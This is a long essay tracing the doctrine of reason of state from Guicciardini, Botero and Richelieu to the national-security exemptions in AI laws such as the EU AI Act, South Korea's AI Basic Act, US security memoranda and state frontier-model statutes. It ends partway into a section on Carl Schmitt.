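# Reason of state and national-security exemptions from AI safety rules

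## What reason of state meant, from Botero to Richelieu

Reason of state (*ragion di Stato* in Italian, *raison d'État* in French) is the doctrine that preserving the state can justify acts that ordinary law or morality forbids. The phrase spread through the Italian courts in the sixteenth century. In the seventeenth, people came to associate it above all with France and Cardinal Richelieu, Louis XIII's chief minister. An official who relies on the doctrine claims that a danger to the state makes it necessary to set a rule aside.

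Reason of state bears on AI law because legislators who write AI safety rules also decide whom those rules will not bind. A national-security exemption is any provision that frees security, military or intelligence activity from a rule that binds others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. Both the exemption and the old doctrine put the safety of the state above the general rule. But Richelieu overrode sitting courts, whereas a modern legislature usually grants its exemption in advance, by public vote, in the law itself. How much this difference matters depends on what the exempt officials may then do and who can check them, and the early writers already disagreed on both points.

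### An accusation before it was a doctrine

Francesco Guicciardini, a Florentine statesman and historian, came close to the phrase in a dialogue on the government of Florence that he wrote in the early 1520s and set in 1494, the year Pisa revolted against Florentine rule. Ballone (2014) summarises the scene in *Laurie Catteeuw, Censures et raisons d'État*, a review of Catteeuw's history of reason of state and censorship. Four members of the Florentine oligarchy discuss whether to murder their Pisan prisoners, who might lead the next revolt if freed. One of the four, Bernardo del Nero, favours harshness. He concedes that talk of killing or imprisoning the Pisans may not be Christian, but says he was speaking according to the "reason and use of states".

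Del Nero defends this cruelty by arguing that anyone who rejects it but still urges every effort to take Pisa speaks no more like a Christian than he does, in a passage quoted in Borrelli's *Reason of State*. His point is that his opponents have already accepted the conquest and object only to part of what it involves. He adds that nearly all states began in violence. Vidal's *Giovanni Botero y su teorización de la razón de estado* connects this remark with the conclusion that appeals to right carry little weight where hardly any ruler holds power by clear right. Critics usually take del Nero to speak for Guicciardini, though Borrelli also finds in Guicciardini a wish that politics should not overrule morals completely.

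The exact phrase "reason of state" appears in a speech that the churchman Giovanni Della Casa addressed to the Emperor Charles V, almost certainly in 1547, asking him to return the city of Piacenza to Duke Ottavio Farnese. Della Casa distinguished civil reason, which is straightforward and constant, from a false and dissolute reason of state that covers fraud and violence with a respectable name. He begged the emperor not to act on reason of state. He used the phrase as an accusation, and it kept that sense for most of the century.

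Campagna points out in *Raison d'État* that Niccolò Machiavelli never used the term "reason of state", although it soon became associated with him. He did supply the idea. A prince may be good where he can, but he must be ready to become violent or devious when circumstances require it, and he needs political prudence to judge when they do. On Campagna's reading, Machiavelli thought a cruel act remained cruel even when it was necessary, and his prince puts the country's salvation above that of his own soul. This position became highly controversial after the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of 1572, when Catholics killed Huguenots (French Protestants) in Paris. Four years later, the Huguenot Innocent Gentillet published an attack on Machiavelli that portrayed both the king's mother, Catherine de' Medici, and the Catholic party as Machiavelli's worthy pupils.

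### Botero's attempt to make it respectable

Giovanni Botero was a former Jesuit who had been secretary to Carlo Borromeo, the Archbishop of Milan, and knew France during its religious wars. In the dedication of *Della ragion di Stato* (1589), he complained that people at the courts of Europe talked constantly of reason of state and cited Machiavelli and the Roman historian Tacitus as authorities on it. He was angered by the claim that reason of state permits some things and conscience others, and called it both irrational and impious.

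So Botero took over the phrase and redefined it. He defined a state as "a stable rule over a people" (in the translation used by Hörcher, 2016, *The Renaissance of Political Realism in Early Modern Europe*), and reason of state as knowledge of the means of founding, preserving and enlarging such a rule. Of these, preserving mattered most. Botero thought that many men could seize a territory by force but few had the wisdom to keep it.

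That definition does not mention breaking a law, and much of the advice that follows from it is administrative. The prince should collect information about his own country and others, learn from the recorded experience of past governments, and avoid novelty. He should rely on the middling ranks, whom Botero considered quiet and easy to govern. Botero thought the poor were dangerous because they had nothing to lose by disorder, so the prince should expel them or give them an interest in peace by setting them to farming or a craft. Botero also condemned cruelty because he thought it ruined the state, and he advised restraint in taxation. He wanted a council of conscience, whose members would include learned theologians and canon lawyers, to discuss every question before the prince put it to his council of state.

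Miceli (2015), in *El poder político en la Modernidad y sus límites*, argues that Botero sincerely placed politics under God's law, and cites his remark that nothing could be madder than breaking that law to leave one's heirs a larger kingdom. But Miceli also finds that Botero wrote almost nothing about a right to resist a prince who breaks it. Botero's limits on the prince therefore rest on the prince's own conscience and on advisers he appoints.

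They also rest on a theory about how the world works. According to Campagna, Botero and other defenders of a "good" reason of state assumed that providence governs human affairs, so policies prosper only where they agree with morality and religion. If that holds, no ruler ever faces an act that is both necessary and wrong, and the problem that Guicciardini posed with his prisoners disappears. Otherwise, Botero has little to offer a ruler who faces such an act. He seems to have felt this difficulty himself, since he wrote in a later supplement to the book that reason of state is not much more than "reason of interest". An early admirer, Apollinare de' Calderini, concluded from his work that princes whose interest is at stake very often obey no other law.

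### Richelieu on proof

Richelieu held power from 1624 until his death in 1642. The *Testament politique*, a book of advice to Louis XIII, opens with his view of the danger. According to the version in Richelieu's *Political Testament* (1906), when the king first brought him into the council, the Huguenots "shared the state" with the crown, the great nobles behaved as though they were not subjects, and the strongest provincial governors acted like sovereigns. Eighteenth-century readers argued over whether he had written the book. According to the Dictionnaire Montesquieu, Montesquieu wavered before deciding in 1743 or 1744 that Richelieu was the author, because he found in it the cardinal's character, passions and prejudices. Most historians now accept it as the work of Richelieu and his secretaries.

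In a chapter on punishment and reward in *Maximes d'Etat, ou Testament politique*, Richelieu writes that justice in ordinary affairs requires authentic proof, and the court must first establish the facts through witnesses or irreproachable documents. But people who plot against the state work with so much cunning and secrecy that clear evidence usually arrives only with the event, when no remedy is left. In such cases, he argues, "pressing conjectures" must sometimes count as sufficient proof, and the government must sometimes begin with the execution, acting first and inquiring afterwards.

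Richelieu admits that these maxims look dangerous, and he limits them. When the king has only conjecture to go on, he should not use the most extreme remedies. He should stop the evil only by what Richelieu calls innocent means, such as sending the suspects away or imprisoning them. If the minister turns out to be wrong, Richelieu argues, the mistake has injured private persons, who are still alive and whose interest does not compare with the public's. Even so, the minister must restrain himself, for fear of opening a door to tyranny.

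This reasoning about error is better than its reputation. Richelieu lowers the standard of proof because waiting may be fatal, but he also lowers the penalty so that a mistake can be partly repaired. Anyone who defends preventive measures today has to make a similar trade. The weakness is in the safeguard, because Richelieu relies on the good conscience and insight of a judicious mind, which he says can infer the future from the present almost as surely as ordinary minds know what is in front of them. That mind belongs to the minister who ordered the arrest, and nobody else reviews his conjecture. Richelieu also sets no limit on how long the imprisonment can last.

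The surrounding pages are harsher. Richelieu writes that in crimes of state the ruler must shut the door to pity and may not set a man's past services against a present offence. To leave a serious crime unpunished, he argues, is to commit it again. His example is the Duke of Montmorency, a rebel whom the crown executed in 1632. When the news reached Madrid, Cardinal Zapata asked two Frenchmen what had caused the duke's death. One said it was the duke's faults, but Zapata replied that it was the clemency of earlier kings.

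### The trial of Marshal de Marillac

Richelieu's government also changed who did the judging. The ordinary high court was the Parlement of Paris, whose judges also registered royal decrees and could object to them. By 1631 the king's mother, Marie de' Medici, and his brother, the Duke of Orléans, had both broken with Richelieu. That year the king sent the Parlement a declaration that made the duke's followers guilty of high treason. The judges hesitated over the declaration, which named one of their own presidents and would condemn him without a hearing.

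*The Life of the Famous Cardinal-Duke de Richlieu*, an English volume of 1695 that is openly hostile to the cardinal, describes what came next. The king ordered the judges to come to the Louvre on foot. His Keeper of the Seals told them that they had power only over the affairs of private men and that matters of state belonged to the sovereign. The king called for the court's register and himself tore out the leaf that recorded their vote. In September he set up a separate chamber in the Arsenal to try his opponents, with two counsellors of state, six masters of requests (royal legal officers) and six members of another royal council, but nobody from the Parlement. When the Parlement forbade these commissioners to act, the king's council annulled the order within days.

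A special commission of this kind, which the crown appointed for a single purpose, tried Marshal Louis de Marillac. He was the brother of a former Keeper of the Seals, and both men belonged to the queen mother's party. The first commission met at Verdun under an order of 13 May 1631. Twelve of its eighteen members were counsellors of the Parlement of Burgundy. The charge was embezzlement, and witnesses swore that Marillac had kept part of the money the king had sent him to fortify the town. The judges examined him, confronted him with the witnesses, and then decreed that he could present a defence. According to the biography, Richelieu had counted on a death sentence. The king's government recalled the commission and dismissed the judges.

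A second commission opened on 11 March 1632 at Rueil, outside Paris, with twenty-four judges, some of them from the first panel. Marillac objected to the whole chamber and to several members by name, some for open and long-standing enmity, and got one removed. The prosecutor cited a statute under which those who defrauded the treasury forfeited "body and estate". Some of the judges answered that in such a case the words meant prison and confiscation. On 8 May the chamber voted thirteen to ten for death, without having examined most of the charges. The biographer reckons that this was a margin of a single vote under the rules for criminal judgments. Custom required the president to collect the votes three times, in case anyone changed his mind, but he collected them only once before pronouncing sentence. Marillac was beheaded in the Place de Grève two days later.

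The biographer is certain that the embezzlement charge was a pretext. France did not usually execute men for embezzlement, and in his account Marillac's real offence was advising the queen mother at Lyon, while the king was gravely ill, to arrest Richelieu if the king died. The biographer was hostile and wrote sixty years later, so his account is weak evidence for a motive, and he reports only as hearsay that Richelieu canvassed the judges one by one. The two commissions, the dismissals and the vote are better supported, because he cites a printed account of the trial, and they make up most of the case against Richelieu even without the alleged motive.

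The case is hard to reconcile with Richelieu's own rule in the *Testament*, whether the crime was theft or a suspected plot. The rule required full proof before sentencing for an ordinary crime like theft, and it allowed nothing harsher than exile or prison for a suspected plot. The commission also shows how much legal procedure can hinder even those who abuse it. The first set of judges insisted on hearing a defence, and ten of the second set, whom the crown had chosen for the purpose, still refused to vote for death.

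### Naudé and the secrets of rule

Gabriel Naudé, a scholar and librarian, went further than Richelieu in his writing. In *Considérations politiques sur les coups d'État* (1639), he used *coup d'État* to mean an act by the state rather than, as now, a seizure of it. He meant the bold and extraordinary acts that princes must carry out in desperate affairs, against the common law and without any form of justice, at the expense of private persons and for the public good. A ruler ordinarily publishes his reasons before he acts, but in a *coup d'État* he strikes without warning and carries out the execution before the sentence is given.

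His readers could remember an example from April 1617, when royal guards killed Concino Concini, the queen mother's favourite, on the orders of the young Louis XIII. The proceedings came afterwards, against Concini's memory and against his widow, Leonora Galigaï, who was beheaded as a witch on 8 July. Naudé's own most notorious example was the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. He defended it and regretted that the killers had left it half done.

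Even Naudé set limits. He held that the prince should use such strokes only in defence, and only from real necessity or for some evident and important public benefit. The prince should proceed slowly and seldom, choose the gentlest means that will serve, and act with reluctance, like a father who lets a surgeon cut off his child's limb. Several of these conditions could appear in a modern statute on emergency powers. But each describes the prince's state of mind, and Naudé's definition rules out anyone who might inspect it, because a stroke that must surprise its victim cannot first go before a judge.

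Secrecy was an old theme. Tacitus had written of the *arcana imperii*, the secrets of rule, and early modern authors used the phrase for the methods that rulers do not explain to subjects. Guicciardini's Florentines talk in private. Jean Bodin, the French theorist of sovereignty, praised Machiavelli in 1566 for revealing the hidden workings of power, but ten years later he feared that subjects who learned of them would rebel. Ballone reports that Naudé dealt with this risk by printing only twelve copies of his book, enough for the people who needed to know. Richelieu's government meanwhile set up its own censorship, separate from the Church's. In 1627 it held Jacques Rondin in the Bastille, accused of writing a libel against the king and his ministers, and the cardinal himself drafted a report on the legal grounds for condemning such writings. By 1649 Naudé had changed his mind. He concluded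 that censors could not keep up with the flood of pamphlets, and that the government would do better to answer its critics in print and teach readers to prefer its case.

### Prudence within the law, or exception to it

"Reason of state" referred to two quite different things. The first was prudence within the law, in which a government uses powers it already has to gather intelligence, fortify a frontier, time a negotiation or keep its plans secret. Most of Botero's book concerns this kind. The second was making an exception to the law, as when a government kills a prisoner without trial or dismisses a court because it may acquit.

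Botero's text is a borderline case because of a sentence he added in the 1598 edition, which says that the term "reason of state" applies chiefly to acts that ordinary reason cannot account for. The historian Peter Burke takes "ordinary reason" to mean ordinary or civil law, which would make Botero a theorist of exceptions to the law after all. Vidal disagrees, arguing that the Latin *ratio* could mean calculation, law or a practical art, and that Botero was writing about an art of government. On her reading, the acts he had in mind go beyond what is known and customary, but he does not suggest that they break the law. This fits the rest of the book, which avoids the question of whether a ruler's title is legitimate. But a prince who wanted permission to break the law could easily have found it in that sentence.

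The two best-known twentieth-century histories of reason of state emphasise different parts of it. Friedrich Meinecke, a German historian who published his study in 1924, saw a permanent conflict between power and morality. The statesman must learn what his particular state needs in order to stay strong, and sooner or later acting on that knowledge will mean doing wrong. Michel Foucault, in lectures at the Collège de France in 1978, was more interested in administration. He described reason of state as a new way of governing that had the state itself as its purpose and worked through statistics, police and a standing diplomatic and military apparatus. In his account, rulers respect the law most of the time because it is useful to them. When it stops being useful they act directly, and this *coup d'État* shows openly that usefulness had always been their reason for obeying the law. The execution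 of Marillac is a clear example of Meinecke's conflict, but Foucault better explains why Botero spent so many pages on farming, crafts and the poor.

Both histories help with AI law. Much security practice is prudence in Botero's sense, and a ministry that keeps the details of a military system secret does not escape any rule by doing so. But some exemptions require no emergency. A scope exclusion, which is an exemption written into a law's definition of what it covers, applies permanently and without anyone deciding to invoke it. An agency outside the scope of a safety law does not even have to persuade itself that its situation is desperate, as Naudé's prince did, though it remains subject to any other laws that cover it.

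Montesquieu, writing a century after Richelieu, accepted that governments must sometimes leave the law. In a passage Campagna quotes, he advised magistrates who had to step outside it to "step back in as soon as possible" and to do the least harm in the meantime. His example was the English bill of attainder, an act of Parliament that condemned a named person who could not be convicted under the ordinary rule of two witnesses. He did not admire the procedure, but Parliament debated the bill in public and the accused could defend himself, protections that Concini did not have. Montesquieu also suspected that princes who talked about reasons of state were often satisfying their own passions, chiefly for power, and he warned that a republic which takes too much revenge on its enemies ends up ruled by the avengers.

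### Four questions to ask of an exemption

These writers disagreed about what a ruler may do, but how dangerous each doctrine was in practice depended on the same four points: who judges the threat to the state, which rules the ruler sets aside, for how long, and whom he tells. They also apply to a clause in an AI statute or an export order.

Botero expects a prince to hear theologians before judging a danger, while Richelieu expects a minister to rely on his own insight. A modern self-judging clause follows Richelieu by letting the party that invokes it decide whether its conditions are met. Courts can produce the same result without such a clause through deference, which means accepting the executive's judgement on security without fully testing it. English judges had to choose whether to defer in the Ship Money case of 1637, when Charles I levied a charge without Parliament on his own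 finding of danger. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later defined sovereignty as the power to decide on the exception.

Richelieu's text relaxes one rule, the standard of proof, and spares the suspect's life, whereas the government that tried Marillac changed the court, replaced the judges and hurried the vote. Similarly, an exemption from publishing test results is much narrower than an exemption from testing, even if a legislature classes both as national-security exemptions.

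A scope exclusion differs from a waiver in how long it lasts. A named official grants a waiver case by case, usually with conditions, a record or an end date. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. It replaces Montesquieu's "as soon as possible" with a specific date, which Richelieu's suspects did not have.

Disclosure affects all the rest because nobody can contest a judgement, a suspended rule or an overdue deadline without knowing about it. John Locke held that an official may act against the law for the public good but must then face the people's verdict, which assumes that the people find out. Naudé preferred that the people not know. Under an AI law, the person who learns of an exempt use might be a regulator, a judge, a member of a legislative committee or an engineer at the company that built the system, and each could take different action.

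## What AI laws exempt for national security

European and South Korean legislators addressed national security in the opening articles of their AI laws, which define what the laws cover. In the United States, presidents have written separate rules for security agencies' own use of AI, while a few states regulate the companies that build the largest models. The exemptions therefore vary a good deal. One may free an agency from a whole statute or from a single safeguard for a year, while those in the state laws mostly let companies withhold information they would otherwise have to publish.

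### Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets heavy duties for uses it classes as high-risk, and adds duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Article 2(3), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, has three paragraphs, and each rules out a different way the Act might have applied to security work.

The EU AI Act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the task. A government can therefore hire a contractor for intelligence work without bringing that work under the Act. These limits largely restate the EU treaties, since Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

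The middle paragraph matters most to suppliers. It excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The words "in so far" tie the exclusion to purpose, so the same software can fall under the Act in one office and outside it in the next. An army's own use of an off-the-shelf commercial product falls outside the Act, whether or not the army modifies the product. The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private company that builds a targeting tool only for a defence ministry has no obligations under the Act for that tool.

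The last paragraph covers systems that never enter the European market. The Act ordinarily applies to a foreign company if its customers use the system's output inside the Union. But a firm that, for example, analyses satellite images on servers abroad and sends only the results to a European defence ministry is exempt as long as the ministry uses those results exclusively for defence.

The exclusion in these last two paragraphs is for AI *systems*. The Act treats general-purpose AI *models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots, as a separate category. The exclusion for scientific research in Article 2(6) names both, while Article 2(3) names only systems. A company that sells a model to the public and also to an air force would therefore struggle to argue that the military sale frees the model from the Act's general duties. Those duties fall on whoever places a model on the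 market, so they may not apply to a model that a company built for one ministry and never marketed.

### A face-recognition system, lent to the police

The Act's preamble explains the word "exclusively" in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. A recital helps courts interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. This one deals mainly with systems that have more than one use.

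A company might build a face-recognition system solely for an intelligence service that wants to find foreign agents in video from railway stations. The Act would cover neither the system nor the company's work on it. The company would not have to write the technical file, check the training data for bias or build in the logs that the Act requires for high-risk biometric systems. The Act's bans would not apply either.

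Two years later the service lends the system to a city police force for a month, to look for a gang of armed robbers. Under Recital 24, a security system used for law enforcement, even temporarily, comes within the Act, and the body using it must ensure that it complies. The Act bans officers from using real-time remote identification, such as scanning faces live in the street, with a few exceptions. Armed robbery is one of the crimes that can justify an exception, but a judge or an independent authority must normally approve the search first.

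If the officers only search recorded footage, the system counts as high-risk, and they need documents that the company never had to write. They can hardly write these themselves, because they do not know which photographs the company used for training, and the intelligence service may treat that information as secret. Once the high-risk duties apply, the police should not use the system until somebody has prepared the documents. Those duties have been slow to take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. When the month ends and the system goes back to the intelligence service, the Act no longer applies to it.

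The outcome would have been different if the company had offered the system to both the service and the police from the start. The system's purpose would not have been exclusively national security, so the company would have had to comply with the Act before selling it, though the service could still have used its own copy outside the Act. If the service had instead bought a product already on sale to police forces, its use would also have been exempt, but the product would have been built to the Act's standard. The exemption reduces safety least when the security buyer uses a product that is also sold to civilian customers.

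The case is harder if the service keeps the system, runs the search itself and gives the police three names. If the police are investigating a robbery, that use is clearly not exclusively for national security, but a search about a bomb plot serves both national security and ordinary policing. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law website, the exclusion is difficult to apply in practice because national security is hard to separate from public security. Negotiators settled the exclusion only in the final stage of their talks, and earlier EU case law on national security might also narrow it.

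Under Article 2(3), a regulator or a court could rule against the government on whether a purpose is exclusively military, so the clause is not self-judging. But neither the article nor the recital requires the intelligence service to record the loan or notify anyone of it. The service and the police decide between themselves what the purpose is, and an outsider can challenge their decision only after learning of the search.

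Article 2(3) exempts a whole field of government, but EU legislators have also written narrower exceptions for particular acts and purposes. In the July 2026 amendments, they banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and explained that the ban should not stop authorities from lawfully producing such material to investigate crime, or testers from checking that a system complies.

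### The Council of Europe and South Korea

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of forty-six states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. A state also "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national-security interests, on the understanding that it conducts them consistently with international law, including human-rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions.

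Under Article 3, a government may choose whether to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but one that declines accepts that other law, including human-rights law, still binds it. This condition is useful because it rules out the argument that exemption from the convention means exemption from all law. It adds little in practice, though, because the states concerned already had those human-rights duties and Article 3 does not require them to report which activities they have left out.

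Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. "Solely" limits the exemption as "exclusively" does in the European text. The National Assembly set the outer limit of the exemption and left the president to specify which systems fall inside it, so the executive can change the list without a new vote. But the decree is public, so a company or citizen can read it and argue that a given system is not covered, whereas the European text has no such list.

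### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 24 October 2024. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules for AI in "national security systems", the computer systems that agencies use for work such as intelligence and military command. Other federal AI came under a separate memorandum from the president's budget office.

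The framework banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. It also banned them from removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some of the bans were conditional. For example, officers could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if the system had been rigorously tested and trained staff supervised the estimates.

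A longer list of "high-impact" uses, such as using biometrics to identify people in real time for military action or classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, was lawful but required safeguards. Before such a use, the agency had to assess the risks in writing, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and, as far as practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

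Under the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), available in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, an agency could seek a waiver from a safeguard but not from a ban. The agency's chief AI officer had to decide personally, in writing and for one specific system. The officer had to find that the safeguard would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Waivers lasted at most a year but could be renewed. The officer had to report each one to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish a yearly count.

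This design was fairly demanding but had obvious weaknesses. "Unacceptable obstacle" could be interpreted broadly, the officer applying it worked for the agency that wanted the waiver, and there was no limit on the number of renewals. Still, each exemption would have left a dated document with a named author.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded the associated guidance. He argued that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy and made the armed forces dependent on single vendors. The new memorandum still requires AI systems to be reliable, tested and controllable. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil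 liberties.

These limits are far more general than the 2024 list. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, whereas the 2024 ban on inferring religion from a face prohibited a specific practice. The published memorandum also has no counterpart to the 2024 rule about nuclear weapons. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, describes the change as a removal of guardrails. That judgment may be too early, because Trump ordered officials to write a new governance policy for national security systems within ninety days, by 3 September, and to keep it consistent with civilian AI rules "to the extent appropriate". He set the same deadline for a classified annex, which could contain stricter or looser rules without the public knowing.

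The most original part of NSPM-11 is about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts in ways inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, agency heads must end its contracts, including subcontracts, as far as the law permits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises AI providers that these policies will probably become terms in government contracts.

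The rule is reasonable, since no army wants a tool that its supplier can switch off in the middle of an operation. But the wording covers much more than remote shutdown. A company that found a dangerous fault would need official approval before changing the model substantially, and might have no way to withdraw it. It is less clear whether the power to "prevent use" includes a contract term against mass surveillance, for example, or training that makes a model refuse certain requests. An official who reads the words broadly could treat either as grounds for ending a contract.

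NSPM-11 also has a waiver, which lets an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, for up to a year, when national security requires the relationship. The 2024 framework's waiver instead let an agency skip a safeguard. Under NSPM-11, the agency head must report the waiver in writing within thirty days to the president's science and technology adviser and national security adviser. The memorandum does not require a public count of waivers. Neither the 2024 framework nor NSPM-11 creates a right that a court could enforce.

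### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California legislature's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also state an intent to create more transparency. Any exemption from these laws would therefore mainly be an exemption from disclosure.

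The newest of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements are for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit.

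The Illinois act's definition of a "person" covers only companies and other non-governmental bodies, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model would not count as a developer. The act's definition of "catastrophic risk" also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". A company must therefore plan for the danger that its model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon, but not for the danger that a lawful military operation using the model kills more than fifty people. The company must still publish its plan and its reports on that model. The exclusion does not apply if the federal use is unlawful.

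Third, a developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect US national security, trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The company decides what qualifies, without needing an official's agreement. This is an unusual form of reason of state, because a private firm decides what to withhold from the public for the country's safety. The firm also has commercial reasons to keep its test results quiet, and could cite national security to hide embarrassing ones.

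The Illinois legislature added checks on these redactions. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The auditor can read the unredacted versions, though the company may forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request the auditor's report, but they receive it subject to the same permitted redactions. A private auditor may therefore know more than the state does about how well a company has complied.

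California's SB 53 has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity and a similar redaction clause. Developers must also keep unredacted copies for at least five years, as LexBlog notes. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. The word "strictly" should limit this exception to cases where the company cannot obey both, but a federal official can still override a state duty by writing a contrary term into a contract.

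The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. A company could therefore use its own judgement to withhold a passage from the public, but it could not withhold that passage from the state unless federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

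### The exemptions compared

| Provision | Who judges | What it sets aside | For how long | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | The user or supplier at first; a regulator or court in a dispute | The whole Act, for systems with an exclusively military, defence or security purpose | Permanently, while the purpose lasts | Nobody has to be notified |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Each state | The whole convention: always for defence, at the state's choice for security | Permanently | No notice required under Article 3 |
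| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 4 | The president, by decree | The whole act, for AI solely for defence or security | Permanently | Anyone can read the decree; no notice of single uses under Article 4 |
| NSM-25 framework, waivers (2024–2026) | The agency's chief AI officer, in writing | Chosen safeguards for one system, but no ban | Up to a year, renewable | Department head and national security adviser within three days; the public through a yearly count |
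| NSPM-11, waivers (2026) | The agency, under a process its head sets up | The duty to drop a supplier | Up to a year | Two presidential advisers within thirty days |
| California SB 53 | The developer, for redactions | Publication of sensitive passages; risks from lawful federal activity; duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | No end date | Readers see a reason for each redaction where secrecy allows |
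| New York RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | The developer, for redactions | Publication of sensitive passages | No end date | State officials on request, less what federal law protects |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, for redactions | Publication of sensitive passages; risks from lawful federal activity | No end date | The auditor in full; the public and state officials in part |

### An exemption that needs no emergency

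The scope exclusions in the first three rows look very different from the practice of Richelieu's time. Naudé's prince had to keep his action secret until he had carried it out, whereas a European defence ministry can cite the article and paragraph that exempt it.

To claim necessity, someone has to assert at a particular time that a specific danger requires a specific rule to give way, and others can then question whether the danger was real. People were still writing about Louis XIII's treatment of the Parlement sixty years later. Under a scope exclusion, nobody has to make such a claim. The exemption depends only on whether the purpose was national security, so an intelligence service that uses an untested face-recognition system does not have to show that it needed to. It would be exempt even if it could easily have met every one of the Act's safety duties.

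There are reasonable arguments for permanent exclusions. If a government could get flexible rules only by declaring an emergency, it would have a motive to declare one and prolong it. Many military uses of AI, such as logistics, are also routine, so it would be strange to treat them as emergency measures. In the European case, the drafters decided only that the Union should not write safety rules for security agencies, not that those agencies should be free of them. The exclusion's effect on safety therefore depends on what other law applies where the AI Act does not.

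### What other law applies to defence

Recital 24 bases the national-security exclusion on member states' responsibility for their own security and on their national rules, which vary by country. For military and defence uses, it calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework", particularly for AI in the use of lethal force.

Some of that law, including the law of armed conflict, is old and binding. It requires any attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive, whether or not a computer helped to choose the target. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of each new weapon. These rules govern what a weapon does, but they have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties to document training data or keep logs. Each state carries out its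 own weapon reviews, usually in private.

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed on a standard for human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles ask for appropriate levels of judgement and care. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 uses "appropriate levels of human judgment". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The proposal the Senate panel approved would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets.

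Trump had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within ninety days and review it every year after that. Tan (2026) wrote *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in July, while that update was still pending, and found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts first met there in 2017. The group's mandate has been to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The framework that the EU's drafters deferred to in 2024 is therefore still unfinished for autonomous weapons. Any rules from the talks would not cover military AI that is not part of a weapon.

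## The view that law cannot bind necessity

Some theorists would call gaps like the missing rules on autonomous weapons unavoidable, though these may only mean that diplomats are slow. They hold that no legislature can restrain a government that believes the state is in danger, because officials will set the rules aside when they matter. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) gave this view its most radical form, and two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, later defended a more practical version. The governments that now want broad AI exemptions make a different argument that shares some of these premises.

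### Schmitt's argument

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins, in George Schwab's translation, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the entire legal order is suspended to deal with it, rather than a police emergency or an ordinary emergency decree.

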